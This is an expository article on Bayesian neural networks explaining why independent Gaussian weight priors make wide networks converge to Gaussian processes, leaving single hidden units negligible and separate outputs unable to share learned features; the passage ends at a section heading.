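# Why independent Gaussian priors make single hidden units negligible, and what this costs in learned features

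## Bayesian neural networks and the idea of a hidden feature

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, instead of one fixed value for each. The modeller chooses a prior distribution before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution, and predictions are averaged over that posterior.

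In 1994 Radford Neal worked out what happens to large networks under a very common prior, which gives every weight its own independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. As the network grows, the functions it computes come to follow a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that needs only matrix algebra to use. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits this discovery with moving machine learning researchers away from neural networks and towards Gaussian processes. But each hidden unit's share of the output also becomes negligible as the network grows, so no single unit can represent a feature of the data.

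### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network in which this happens takes p input numbers, x_1 to x_p, and returns one output number:

f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j h_j(x), where h_j(x) = tanh(a_j + Σ_i u_ij x_i)

Each h_j(x) is a hidden unit, called "hidden" because the data include inputs and outputs but no values for anything in between. Unit j multiplies each input x_i by a weight u_ij, sums the results, adds a constant a_j (its bias), and passes the total through tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. The network multiplies each unit's value by its output weight v_j, sums the results, and adds an output bias b, which shifts the whole function up or down. The number of hidden units is the width, H. The numbers a, b, u and v are all loosely called "weights".

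A cruder hidden unit replaces tanh with a step function, equal to +1 when the total is positive and −1 otherwise. With a single input, a step unit is flat everywhere except at x = −a_j/u_j, where its total crosses zero and its value jumps, up if u_j is positive and down if u_j is negative. A tanh unit with large a_j and u_j behaves almost the same way.

Suppose a function has one input, which lies between 0 and 1, and equals −1 on one side of a point c and +1 on the other. We don't know c or which side is high in advance. The function might describe a switch that trips at an unknown temperature. One step unit can represent any such function if b = 0, v = 1, the unit jumps at c, and the sign of u matches the direction of the jump.

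### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Ordinary training searches for one set of weights that fits the data well. The Bayesian method considers every possible set of weights and uses the data to update how probable each one is. A typical prior draws each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero, using one standard deviation for the u's, another for the v's, and so on. The likelihood is the probability of the observed outputs if a given set of weights were the true one. For numerical outputs, modellers usually assume that each observation equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and the prediction at a new input is the network's output averaged over the posterior. No formula gives this average for a real network, so *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation that visits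 each region of the space of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

We can work through the procedure for the switch without simulation. Suppose the prior makes all values of c between 0 and 1 equally likely, as well as both directions, and the observations have no noise. Observing −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 1 determines the direction but leaves c anywhere between 0 and 1. Also observing +1 at x = 0.5 gives zero likelihood to every c above 0.5, so the posterior for c becomes uniform between 0 and 0.5. The function is then known to be +1 everywhere from x = 0.5 to x = 1, although it was observed only at the two ends of that interval.

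### Why the prior over functions is what counts

In the switch example, the prior was about the location of a jump, which a person could have an opinion on. That is rarely true of the weights in a larger network. Neal (1994), in the technical report *Priors for Infinite Networks*, wrote that a prior over weights "lacks any direct meaning" and that what matters is the prior over functions it implies.

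One reason is that very different weights can give the same function. Renumbering the hidden units doesn't change the function. Reversing the signs of a_j, v_j and all the u_ij of a tanh unit doesn't change it either, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the sign change in the unit's output cancels the one in v_j. A network with ten hidden units therefore has, in general, 10! × 2^10, or about 3.7 billion, weight settings that compute the same function. A unit with v_j = 0 adds further duplicates, since its input weights can take any value. The probability of a function depends on how much of the weight space produces it, which the prior density at a single setting does not measure. Wolpert concluded in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* that a training method that finds the most probable weights needs a correction term to find the most probable function.

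The way to understand a prior over weights is to draw weights from it, plot the resulting functions, and see whether they look like plausible answers. Neal (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, did this for students with networks of 100 hidden units. The plots, unlike any single weight, show that the standard deviation of the u's controls how wiggly the functions are, the standard deviation of the a's controls the range of inputs over which they wiggle, and the standard deviation of the v's controls how far they swing up and down.

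### Gaussian processes

One can also define a distribution over functions directly, without weights, most conveniently with a Gaussian process. If f is drawn from a Gaussian process, its values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. To specify that distribution, one needs only the mean at each input, which modellers usually set to zero, and the kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A large kernel value means that f(x) and f(x′) tend to be high together and low together. In *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, Wilson and Adams (2013) say that the choice of kernel affects performance as profoundly as the choice of architecture and learning rate does for a neural network.

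Prediction takes two formulas. Let t be the list of observed values, C the table of their covariances with one another, k the list of their covariances with the value to be predicted, and V the prior variance of that value. The prediction is a Gaussian with

mean = kᵀ C⁻¹ t and variance = V − kᵀ C⁻¹ k

The kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) produces very smooth functions. We can use it to predict f(0.75) from the first two observations of the switch, −1 at x = 0 and +1 at x = 1. The covariance of f(0.75) with the value at 0 is 0.57 and with the value at 1 is 0.94, while the two observed values have covariance 0.37 with each other. From these covariances, the formula gives a weighted sum of the observations, 0.26 × (−1) + 0.84 × (+1) = 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The nearer observation gets more weight, and the uncertainty shrinks close to the data.

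That is sensible for a smooth function, but the switch is not smooth, and even a kernel matched to the switch prior does not fix the problem. Under that prior, f(x) and f(x′) are equal unless c falls between x and x′, which happens with probability |x − x′|, so their covariance is 1 − 2|x − x′|. A Gaussian process with this kernel exists, and it has the same means and covariances as the switch prior. But its functions, unlike switches, have no jumps and wander like the path of a diffusing particle.

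| Prior | f(0.5), given −1 at 0 and +1 at 1 | f(0.75), given also +1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One step unit, unknown jump | −1 or +1, equally likely | exactly +1 |
| Gaussian process, smooth kernel | mean 0, standard deviation 0.34 | mean 1.29, standard deviation 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, matched kernel | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | mean 1, standard deviation 0.71 |

All three priors give the same best guess at 0.5, which is zero. The switch never takes that value, but the average of many possible jumps is a ramp. The priors differ in everything else. After the third observation, the smooth kernel's prediction overshoots to 1.29, nearly six standard deviations from the truth. The matched kernel gives the right mean but still has high uncertainty, on a stretch where someone who believed in a single jump would be certain.

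The variance formula explains the failure because it does not include the observed values t. With a given kernel, the uncertainty therefore depends on where the observations lie, not on their values. But for the switch, the values determine where the jump is: a +1 at 0.5 puts it on the left, and a −1 puts it on the right. In *Regression and Classification Using Gaussian Process Priors*, Neal (1998) notes that, more generally, a Gaussian process cannot express the belief that a function has a discontinuity at an unknown location. One remedy in that paper is to give the kernel adjustable parameters whose effects vary from place to place. The prior is no longer Gaussian once it is averaged over those parameters.

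### What a hidden feature was meant to be

The hope that hidden units would learn features dates from the 1980s. In the perceptron, an earlier kind of network, the units that analysed the input were fixed by hand. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described a procedure that adjusts every weight, including those into the hidden units, to reduce the error at the output. As a result, they wrote, the hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain".

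In the first of their two examples, a network had to decide whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. It learned to do so with only two hidden units, after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. In each unit, the weights on mirrored positions came out equal in size and opposite in sign, so the contributions from a symmetrical pattern cancel and both units stay off. The weights on either side of the middle were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which ensures that no other pattern cancels. One can therefore tell what the units do from their weights.

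In the other example, Rumelhart and colleagues took two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all, and trained a network on facts of the form "this person has this relation to that person". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked nationality or age. Yet among the six hidden units that received the first person's identity, one came to separate the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network was trained on 100 of the 104 possible facts and got the remaining four right. Rumelhart and colleagues attributed this to hidden features that captured the structure of the task. Four test cases are not many, but the hidden units could also be inspected directly.

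Neal uses the term more narrowly. In his 2022 talk, a network can find "hidden features" from the data when some individual hidden units have significant effects on the output. A hidden feature in this sense needs a single unit that responds to an important aspect of the data and has an output weight large enough to matter. The step unit in the switch example qualifies because the function becomes flat without it.

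The same switch can also come from a thousand step units that all jump at c, each with an output weight of 0.001. The function is identical and the hidden layer has clearly learned where the jump is, but deleting any one unit changes almost nothing. The network has no hidden feature in Neal's sense, though most researchers today would call this feature learning. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, for instance, take feature learning to be absent when the network's internal representations of the data do not depend on the outputs it is trained to produce. This test applies to the layer as a whole, so a network could pass it without having a hidden feature in Neal's sense. The loss of hidden features and the loss of feature learning therefore need separate arguments.

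Wilson and Adams, citing David MacKay, describe Gaussian processes in their usual form as smoothing devices and no realistic replacement for networks that were supposed to discover hidden features. With the smooth kernel above, all we can learn about the covariance from data is how quickly the function varies. Wilson and Adams also showed that this limitation comes partly from the kernel. They built a more flexible one and fitted its parameters to 200 months of carbon dioxide readings from Hawaii. The fitted kernel captured the yearly cycle, and its 95% prediction band contained the actual readings for the following 301 months. So a Gaussian process can discover a pattern when its kernel can adapt to the data. However, their kernel treats all places alike, so it suits a pattern that keeps repeating but doesn't help with a jump that happens once.

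Neal arrived at Gaussian processes by studying neural networks. The function behind a real problem is seldom a sum of a few tanh curves, so a network with only a few hidden units is hard to defend as a statement of belief, and a Bayesian with a suitable prior has no need to keep the network small. Neal therefore studied the prior over functions as the number of hidden units, H, goes to infinity. With independent Gaussian weights, that prior is a Gaussian process, which cannot express the switch, even though a single hidden unit could have represented it exactly.

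## Why each hidden unit's contribution vanishes

The step unit that represents the switch has an output weight of 1. In a wide network with independent Gaussian weights, the prior makes an output weight of that size almost impossible because a great many independent contributions have to add up to an output of ordinary size. The Gaussian shape has little to do with this. Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, the book version of the 1994 report, derived the consequences for a network with one hidden layer using only means, variances and the central limit theorem.

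### The variance of the sum

Take the network f(x) = b + Σ_j v_j h_j(x) and fix one input x. Under the prior, each hidden unit's bias and input weights are independent of the other units' and have the same distributions, so the values h_1(x), h_2(x) and so on are independent and identically distributed. Let V(x) be the mean of h_j(x)² under the prior. It is at most 1 for tanh and step units.

The output weight v_j has mean zero and standard deviation σ_v, and it is independent of h_j(x). So

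mean of v_j h_j(x) = E[v_j] E[h_j(x)] = 0

variance of v_j h_j(x) = E[v_j²] E[h_j(x)²] = σ_v² V(x)

Variances of independent terms add. With H units and an output bias of standard deviation σ_b,

variance of f(x) = σ_b² + H σ_v² V(x)

If σ_v stays fixed while H grows, this variance grows without limit. With σ_v = 1, a network of 10,000 step units has outputs of around 100 in size, and a network of a million units has outputs of around 1,000. To get a sensible limit, the modeller has to shrink σ_v² in proportion to 1/H, which means

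σ_v = ω H^(−1/2)

where the constant ω sets the overall scale. The variance is then σ_b² + ω² V(x) at every width. Shrinking σ_v any faster, say as 1/H, would send the variance of the sum to zero and leave only the bias.

### From the sum to a Gaussian process

The variance no longer depends on H, but the shape of the distribution does. Its cumulants show how. These are a series of numbers that describe a distribution: the first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, the fourth measures the weight of the tails, and so on. A Gaussian has zeros everywhere after the second, and no other distribution does. Cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by c multiplies its r-th cumulant by c^r. With the scaling above, one unit's r-th cumulant is a constant times H^(−r/2), so H units together have a constant times

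H × H^(−r/2) = H^(1 − r/2)

For the variance, r = 2 and the power of H is zero. The third cumulant falls as H^(−1/2), the fourth as 1/H, and later ones faster. Only the variance stays nonzero as H grows, so the limit is Gaussian. This argument requires every cumulant to exist, which is true for tanh units with Gaussian weights. The same result follows from the central limit theorem, which requires only finite variance.

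In a Gaussian process, the outputs at any finite set of inputs must be jointly Gaussian, not just Gaussian at each input. For example, a single step unit with values ±1 and a zero-mean Gaussian output weight gives a Gaussian f(x) at every x, since flipping the sign of the weight leaves its distribution unchanged. But f(x′) equals either f(x) or −f(x), depending on where the jump is, so the two are not jointly Gaussian. With many units, take any weighted sum of outputs, such as 3f(x) − 2f(x′). Apart from the bias, it equals Σ_j v_j [3h_j(x) − 2h_j(x′)], which is again a sum of H independent terms with mean zero and a common distribution, so it also becomes Gaussian as H grows. If every weighted sum of a set of values is Gaussian, the values are jointly Gaussian. The output bias is a single term, so its prior must itself be Gaussian.

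To find the kernel, multiply f(x) by f(x′) and average over the prior. Products that involve two different units drop out, because E[v_j v_k] = 0. What remains is

k(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[h(x) h(x′)]

where the expectation runs over the bias and input weights of one unit. This formula is exact at every width, even for H = 1. Widening the network leaves the means and covariances as they were and changes only the rest of the distribution.

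The switch prior loses most of its certainty when only a few units are added. This can be shown with a network of H step units and no bias, in which each unit's jump is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, is equally likely to go up or down, and has output weight H^(−1/2). With one unit, this is exactly the switch prior, and with infinitely many it is the Gaussian process with the matched kernel 1 − 2|x − x′|. The observations are again −1 at x = 0 and +1 at both x = 0.5 and x = 1, which are possible only if H is a perfect square. Given these observations, an average of (H − 1)/2 units have yet to jump at x = 0.5, with equal numbers of upward and downward jumps. Each of these units has an even chance of jumping before x = 0.75, and each jump moves the output by 2H^(−1/2), so the prediction for f(0.75) has mean 1 and variance (1 − 1/H)/2. Its standard deviation is 0 with one unit, 0.61 with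 four, 0.70 with a hundred and 0.71 in the limit.

### The kernel in closed form

Neal's derivation establishes that the limiting Gaussian process exists, but to predict with it one needs a formula for E[h(x)h(x′)]. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, found one for two kinds of hidden unit. The first kind applies the error function, an S-shaped curve very close to a rescaled tanh. If the biases and input weights are Gaussian with standard deviations σ_a and σ_u, then

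E[h(x) h(x′)] = (2/π) arcsin( 2s(x, x′) / √((1 + 2s(x, x)) (1 + 2s(x′, x′))) )

where s(x, x′) = σ_a² + σ_u² Σ_i x_i x′_i is the covariance of the totals that enter the unit at the two inputs.

With one input, σ_a = 2 and σ_u = 10, the formula gives a correlation of 0.29 between the outputs at 0 and 0.5 (without an output bias), and of −0.57 between those at −0.5 and 0.5. The second correlation is negative because about three quarters of the units switch sign between −0.5 and 0.5. For inputs far from the origin, the expectation approaches 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between x and x′ as seen from the origin. This is because a boundary in a random direction separates the two inputs with probability θ/π, and the unit then has opposite signs at them.

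Williams's second kind of unit is a Gaussian bump, exp(−|x − u|²/(2σ_g²)), with a random centre u. When the centres are spread over a region much wider than the data, the kernel is nearly proportional to exp(−|x − x′|²/(4σ_g²)). With σ_g = 1/2, this is the smooth kernel that overshot on the switch. So both kernels that failed on the switch correspond to networks of very many units.

The kernel depends on the shape of the hidden unit. Neal points out that for smooth units, the correlation between outputs at nearby inputs falls with the square of the distance between the inputs, which gives smooth functions. For step units it falls in proportion to the distance, which gives wandering functions like those of the matched kernel. The kernel also depends on the whole distribution of the input weights, because E[h(x)h(x′)] is an average over that distribution. It depends on the output weights only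 through ω.

Given a formula for the kernel, predicting from n observations takes on the order of n³ arithmetic operations and requires no simulation over weights. Williams called it somewhat paradoxical that "it may be easier to compute with infinite networks than finite ones".

### How small one unit becomes

Suppose the hidden units are step units, ω = 1, and there is no output bias. For given output weights, the variance of f(x) over the random hidden units is Σ_k v_k², and unit j's share of it is v_j²/Σ_k v_k². The average share is always 1/H. But one large unit is enough for a hidden feature, so the largest share is a better test than the average. The table gives the median largest share over Gaussian draws of the output weights, and the expected number of weights with absolute value above 0.1.

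| Width H | Standard deviation of an output weight | Largest unit's typical share | Expected number of weights above 0.1 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 7% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.16% | 10^−19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.0025% | below 10^−2000 |

The largest of many Gaussian draws grows very slowly with their number. It is typically 2.7 standard deviations from zero among 100 draws, 4.0 among 10,000 and 5.0 among a million, while the standard deviation of the weights falls by a factor of ten at each step. With H hidden units, the largest weight's share of the sum of squared weights is therefore somewhat less than 2 ln(H)/H.

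The largest jump that any single unit contributes to the function is about 0.54 at H = 100, 0.08 at H = 10,000 and 0.01 at H = 1,000,000, while the whole output has a standard deviation of 1. The switch requires a jump of 2, which a single unit can produce only if its output weight is at least 1. The expected number of units with a weight that large is 0.32 in a network with one hidden unit, 0.016 with ten and 10^−21 with a hundred.

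No small group of units dominates either. At any large width, it takes the top 12% or so of units, ranked by the size of their output weights, to supply half of the variance. At H = 10,000, that is about 1,240 units.

### Which premises matter

Neal's argument rests on five premises:

1. The hidden units, each taken with its output weight, are independent of one another.
2. They all have the same distribution.
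3. Each contribution v_j h_j(x) has mean zero and finite variance.
4. The output weights shrink as H^(−1/2), and their distribution otherwise keeps its shape.
5. The width goes to infinity while the number of inputs under consideration stays fixed.

None of these requires the output weights to be Gaussian. The next table compares different priors, still with step units and a width of 10,000.

| Prior | Largest unit's typical share | Limit as H grows |
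|---|---|---|
| Gaussian output weights | 0.16% | Gaussian process |
| Uniform output weights | 0.03% | the same Gaussian process |
| Laplace output weights | 0.46% | the same Gaussian process |
| Cauchy output weights | does not go to zero | not Gaussian |
| Gaussian, one unit with half of the total variance | 31% | not a Gaussian process |
| Gaussian, standard deviation fixed at 1 | 0.16% | none: the variance diverges |
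| Gaussian, one random scale common to all units | 0.16% | a mixture of Gaussian processes |
| Gaussian, all units jump at the same place | 0.16% | one step of random height |

Uniform, Laplace and Gaussian priors with equal variances all give the same limit, even though the uniform distribution has no tails and the Laplace has heavier tails than the Gaussian. So replacing the Gaussian with another distribution of finite variance does not preserve hidden features. The Cauchy distribution has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite, and under a Cauchy prior some units' contributions stay large at any width.

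In the fifth row, the units are not identically distributed. One unit's output weight has variance 1/2, and the other units' weights split the remaining 1/2 equally. That unit's jump stays visible however many other units there are. The output at any single input is still Gaussian, for the reason given above, but the joint distribution of the outputs at two inputs is not.

In the row without scaling, the output grows without limit as H increases, but the shares are the same as before. Dividing the output by √H brings back the Gaussian process. Each unit is small compared with all the others combined because many output weights have the same finite-variance distribution, not because of the scaling, which only keeps the output finite.

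The units in the last two rows are not independent. Modellers often don't know σ_v, so they give it a prior. Williams notes that this makes the units dependent, so the central limit theorem no longer applies to the network as a whole. For any fixed σ_v, however, the limit is still a Gaussian process, and the common factor cancels from every unit's share. The network's overall scale can therefore be learned from data while each unit remains negligible.

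In the last row, every unit has the same bias and input weights, so the network computes a single step of random height, much like the thousand coinciding step units described earlier. A Gaussian process therefore requires hidden units that are not only negligible but also vary independently, so that their jumps fall in different places and blur together.

The zero-mean assumption matters mostly for units whose outputs are not symmetric around zero. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its total when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average output is positive. If all the output weights were +H^(−1/2), the mean of the sum would be √H times that average, which grows without limit as H increases. Step and tanh units with symmetric priors on their input weights average to zero, so the switch example could use positive output weights throughout.

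### An exact condition for "negligible"

Small variances are not enough to make units negligible. Suppose each output weight is 0 with probability 1 − 1/H, and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chances. The weights are independent and identically distributed with mean zero and variance 1/H, as Gaussian weights with ω = 1 would be. But on average only one unit in the network has a nonzero output weight, and that weight is +1 or −1 however large H is. The limit is therefore not Gaussian, and a single unit can produce the switch. This prior violates only the fourth premise's requirement that the distribution keep its shape as it shrinks.

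The condition that separates the two cases is due to the Finnish mathematician Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg. Write X_j for the contribution v_j h_j(x) and s² for the sum of the variances of all the contributions. Lindeberg's condition is that for every ε > 0,

(1/s²) Σ_j E[X_j² ; |X_j| > εs] → 0 as H → ∞

where the expectation counts X_j² only when |X_j| exceeds εs, and counts 0 otherwise. The left side is the fraction of the variance that comes from contributions larger than ε standard deviations of the sum. If this fraction disappears for every ε, however small, the units are negligible in the exact sense that the central limit theorem needs.

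With step units, ω = 1 and ε = 0.1, the fraction for Gaussian output weights is 80% at H = 100, 1.9% at H = 1,000 and 10^−21 at H = 10,000. For Laplace weights it is 83%, 18% and 0.008%. For the weights that are mostly zero, it stays at 100%. If a distribution has finite variance and keeps its shape while its width shrinks as H^(−1/2), the fraction always goes to zero, because the threshold moves further into the tail.

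Suppose the units are independent, the chance of a noticeable contribution from any given unit goes to zero, and the sum of their contributions converges to a distribution with some spread. Then the limit is Gaussian exactly when the largest contribution in the layer goes to zero in probability. So a modeller who singles out no unit in advance can't have both a Gaussian limit and independent units that occasionally stand out.

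### Several hidden layers

In a network with two hidden layers, the total input to unit k of the second layer is a_k + Σ_j w_kj h_j(x), which has the same form as the output of a network with one hidden layer. If the weights w_kj shrink as H^(−1/2), this input becomes a Gaussian process as the first layer widens. Neal credits Lee and colleagues with applying the central limit theorem layer by layer in this way.

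Second-layer units are not independent at finite width, because they all receive the same first-layer values. A draw that makes those values large tends to make every second-layer total large in magnitude, but with random signs, so the totals are uncorrelated but dependent. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021) proved in *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units* that two such totals exceed positive thresholds together at least as often as they would if they were independent. In simulations with 2, 5 and 10 units per layer, they found that this dependence weakened as the width increased.

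It disappears in the limit because of a quantity that we can call the kernel given the hidden units. Hold the first layer fixed and let only the weights w_kj vary. The second-layer totals are then independent Gaussian variables, and each has the covariance

σ_a² + (ω²/H) Σ_j h_j(x) h_j(x′)

The sum divided by H is an average over independent units, so it settles down to its expectation as H grows. Every draw of the first layer then gives the same kernel. With no common fluctuation left, the second-layer units become independent, and the argument can start again. Each layer's kernel follows from that of the layer before:

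K_(ℓ+1)(x, x′) = σ_b² + ω² E[h(G(x)) h(G(x′))]

Here G is a Gaussian process with kernel K_ℓ, h is the function each unit applies to its total input, σ_b is the standard deviation of the biases at that level, and K_1 is the covariance s(x, x′) from Williams's formula.

This derivation lets the first layer become infinitely wide before the second. *Non-asymptotic approximations of Gaussian neural networks via second-order Poincaré inequalities* (2023) calls this "sequential growth" and credits Matthews and colleagues (2018) with handling the harder case of "joint growth", in which all layers widen together. The limit is a Gaussian process in both cases.

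Single units are also negligible in deeper networks. Removing one first-layer unit changes each of the H second-layer totals by order H^(−1/2). Each change reaches the output through a weight that is also of order H^(−1/2), so it contributes a term of order 1/H. Because the weights have random signs, the H terms add up to a total of order H^(−1/2), the same as with one hidden layer.

Except for the weights on the inputs, the shape of the weight distribution matters as little in deep networks as in shallow ones. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the weights with Gaussian ones of the same mean and variance, one layer at a time, and bounded the resulting change in the output's distribution. The original weights need only a finite third moment. In a simulation with three hidden layers and Laplace weights, the output's distribution moved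 steadily closer to the Gaussian limit as the width increased from 16 to 8,192. They kept the weights on the inputs Gaussian. These weights do not shrink as the hidden layers widen, so their distribution affects the limit.

All of this assumes a fixed number of layers. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proved that the Gaussian limit still holds when the depth grows with the width, up to the order of (log₂ H)^(1/3). This expression grows extremely slowly, from 1.9 at H = 100 to 2.7 at H = 1,000,000.

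### How wide is wide enough

Williams expected the difference between a finite network and the limiting Gaussian process to shrink as H^(−1/2), where H is the number of hidden units, and tested this on one-input data drawn from the limiting process. A finite network generally needed hundreds of hidden units to predict about as well as the Gaussian process, but the number varied a lot between data sets, and ten were sometimes enough.

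With Gaussian weights, the output converges to a Gaussian faster than Williams expected. The weights' distribution is symmetric, so the third cumulant of the output is zero at every width, and the leading error comes from the fourth, which falls as 1/H. In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) bounded the distance from the Gaussian limit for deep networks by a power of the width and proved that their bounds are the best possible in one dimension. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (2025) establishes the 1/H rate for the joint distribution at a finite set of inputs, under conditions that ensure the limiting Gaussian is nondegenerate. One of its two measures of distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

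Skewed weights have a nonzero third cumulant, which falls only as H^(−1/2). Celli's bound for general weights is also of order H^(−1/2). *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2025) gives a bound of order H^(−1/6) for networks with one hidden layer. Celli's rate improves on this earlier one, although the two results measure distance differently.

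These rates apply to a fixed set of inputs, and their constants can grow with the size of the set. In *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) show that for one hidden layer with polynomial activations, the bound on the total error over n inputs is of order √(n/H). The width therefore has to grow at least as fast as the number of inputs for the bound to be informative. By this measure, a network of 10,000 units is close to its limit at a hundred inputs, but the bound is uninformative at a million. The bound on the error per input does not depend on n. Wiederhold and colleagues used this per-input bound to bound the largest gap between the network and a suitably matched Gaussian process over a bounded region, again at the rate H^(−1/2).

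## Why separate outputs stop sharing features

A network that predicts several quantities can compute all its outputs from the same hidden units, with separate output weights for each. If the data for one output make a hidden unit detect a useful feature, the other outputs can use that feature too. This is the main reason for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several related tasks. Sharing should help most when some of the tasks have little data. Wilson, Knowles and Ghahramani (2011), in *Gaussian Process Regression Networks*, count it among the original motivations for neural networks, and write that in the infinite limit "this ability was lost". As Neal points out, different outputs of an infinitely wide network with independent Gaussian weights compute independent functions.

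### From uncorrelated to independent

Take a network with two outputs:

f_1(x) = b_1 + Σ_j v_j1 h_j(x) and f_2(x) = b_2 + Σ_j v_j2 h_j(x)

All the weights and biases are independent, and the output weights and biases have mean zero. The covariance between the first output at x and the second at x′ is then

Σ_j Σ_k E[v_j1] E[v_k2] E[h_j(x) h_k(x′)] = 0

The outputs are uncorrelated at every width, but they can still depend on each other. With a single step unit, both outputs jump at the same place, so anyone who knows where f_1 jumps also knows where f_2 does.

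In a wide network, the central limit theorem removes this dependence. The earlier argument for one output at several inputs also applies to values from both outputs. Apart from the biases, any weighted sum of these values is a sum of H independent, identically distributed terms, so the values become jointly Gaussian as H goes to infinity. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so f_1 and f_2 are independent functions in this limit, even though every hidden unit feeds both.

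The dependence between outputs fades as the number of hidden units, H, grows. Suppose the hidden units are step units, and each has a 10% chance of jumping within some short interval. If M of them jump, the changes in f_1 and f_2 across the interval both have variance 4M/H (with ω = 1). Because both variances depend on M, a large change in one output makes a large change in the other more likely. The correlation between the two squared changes is 0.31 with one hidden unit, 0.19 with ten, 0.04 with a hundred and 0.0005 with 10,000. It disappears because M/H approaches 0.1, so both variances become nearly constant.

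### Learning two tasks at once

If the noise in the two sets of observations is independent, the likelihood is a product of one factor for f_1 and another for f_2. The prior factors the same way, so the posterior does too. Training one infinitely wide network on both tasks therefore gives the same predictions as training two separate networks. Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021), in *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*, define a model as unable to benefit from multi-task learning if deleting the data for all other tasks never changes its predictions for the remaining one. Gaussian processes with a fixed kernel and independent outputs meet this definition.

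Tasks can still influence each other in two ways that don't involve hidden features. A classifier usually converts its outputs into class probabilities that add up to one, so its likelihood depends on all the outputs together. The modeller can also learn a kernel parameter from the data, such as the standard deviation of the input weights, and use the same value for every output. Data on one task then help determine how wiggly the functions are for all of them. *Multi-task Gaussian Process Prediction* (Bonilla, Chai and Williams) cites several earlier models that connect tasks only through a common kernel.

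### Correlating the weights out of each unit

An obvious repair is to give the two output weights of each hidden unit a correlation ρ, while keeping different units independent. The covariance between f_1(x) and f_2(x′) becomes

ρ ω² E[h(x) h(x′)]

If a hidden unit's weights to different outputs are correlated, the limit is still a Gaussian process, but its outputs are dependent. Dependence between the weights is not enough if they have finite variance and are uncorrelated. For example, a unit's two weights might tend to have large or small magnitudes together but have independent signs. The outputs would still become independent, because the Gaussian limit retains only the covariances. Neal's fix, a random scale shared by all the weights out of a unit, therefore also needs heavy tails.

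Correlation fixes the direction of the link. Let Δ_1 and Δ_2 be the changes in the two outputs between one input and another, each with standard deviation s. Once Δ_1 is known, Δ_2 is Gaussian with

mean = ρΔ_1 and variance = (1 − ρ²)s²

A large rise in f_1 makes a rise in f_2 more likely when ρ is positive and a fall more likely when ρ is negative. When ρ = 0, the change in f_1 gives no information about the change in f_2. No value of ρ lets a large change in f_1 indicate that f_2 also changes a lot without indicating the direction.

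### A common jump in unknown directions

Suppose a heater and a fan switch at the same unknown temperature c, and we don't know whether each turns on or off as the temperature rises. We code the two states as −1 and +1, rescale temperature to run from 0 to 1, and assume that every c and every combination of directions is equally likely. A network with one step unit can represent every such pair of functions. The unit jumps at c, and its two output weights are each +1 or −1.

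No Gaussian prior can express this belief. Reversing the sign of f_2 leaves the belief unchanged, because both directions are equally likely. If a Gaussian prior has the same symmetry, each covariance between f_1(x) and f_2(x′) must equal its own negative, so it must be zero and the outputs are independent. But the heater and the fan are not independent, since they switch at the same temperature. The argument holds for any kernel, so no choice of hidden unit or way of correlating the outputs gives a Gaussian prior that expresses the belief.

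Suppose we observe f_1 without noise at x = 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, and it is −1 up to x = 0.30 and +1 from x = 0.31. We observe f_2 only at x = 0, where it is +1. The table gives the predictions for f_2 at other values of x, with standard deviations in brackets. The Gaussian processes use the matched kernel 1 − 2|x − x′|.

| Prior | f_2(0.30) | f_2(0.31) | f_2(0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step unit, common jump | +1 exactly | −1 exactly | −1 exactly |
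| Gaussian process, independent outputs | 0.40 (0.92) | 0.38 (0.92) | −0.50 (0.87) |
| Gaussian process, ρ = −0.9 | 0.94 (0.40) | −0.86 (0.40) | −0.95 (0.38) |
| Gaussian process, ρ = +0.9 | −0.14 (0.40) | 1.62 (0.40) | −0.05 (0.38) |

With independent outputs, the 101 observations of f_1 have no effect on the prediction of f_2. With ρ = −0.9, the predictions are good because the assumed direction happens to be right. With ρ = +0.9, the prediction rises by 1.76 where f_2 falls by 2, and at 0.31 it is more than six standard deviations from the truth.

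A modeller could learn the sign of ρ from the data, which works in this example. If ρ = −0.9 and ρ = +0.9 are equally probable beforehand, the one observation of f_2 makes −0.9 about 13,000 times as probable as +0.9, because f_2(0) is +1 and f_1(0) is −1. The prior is then a mixture of two Gaussian processes, which is no longer Gaussian. However, one value of ρ applies to the whole function. If both outputs jump at the same two places, in the same direction at one and in opposite directions at the other, neither sign is right for both jumps.

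### Gaussian processes with linked outputs

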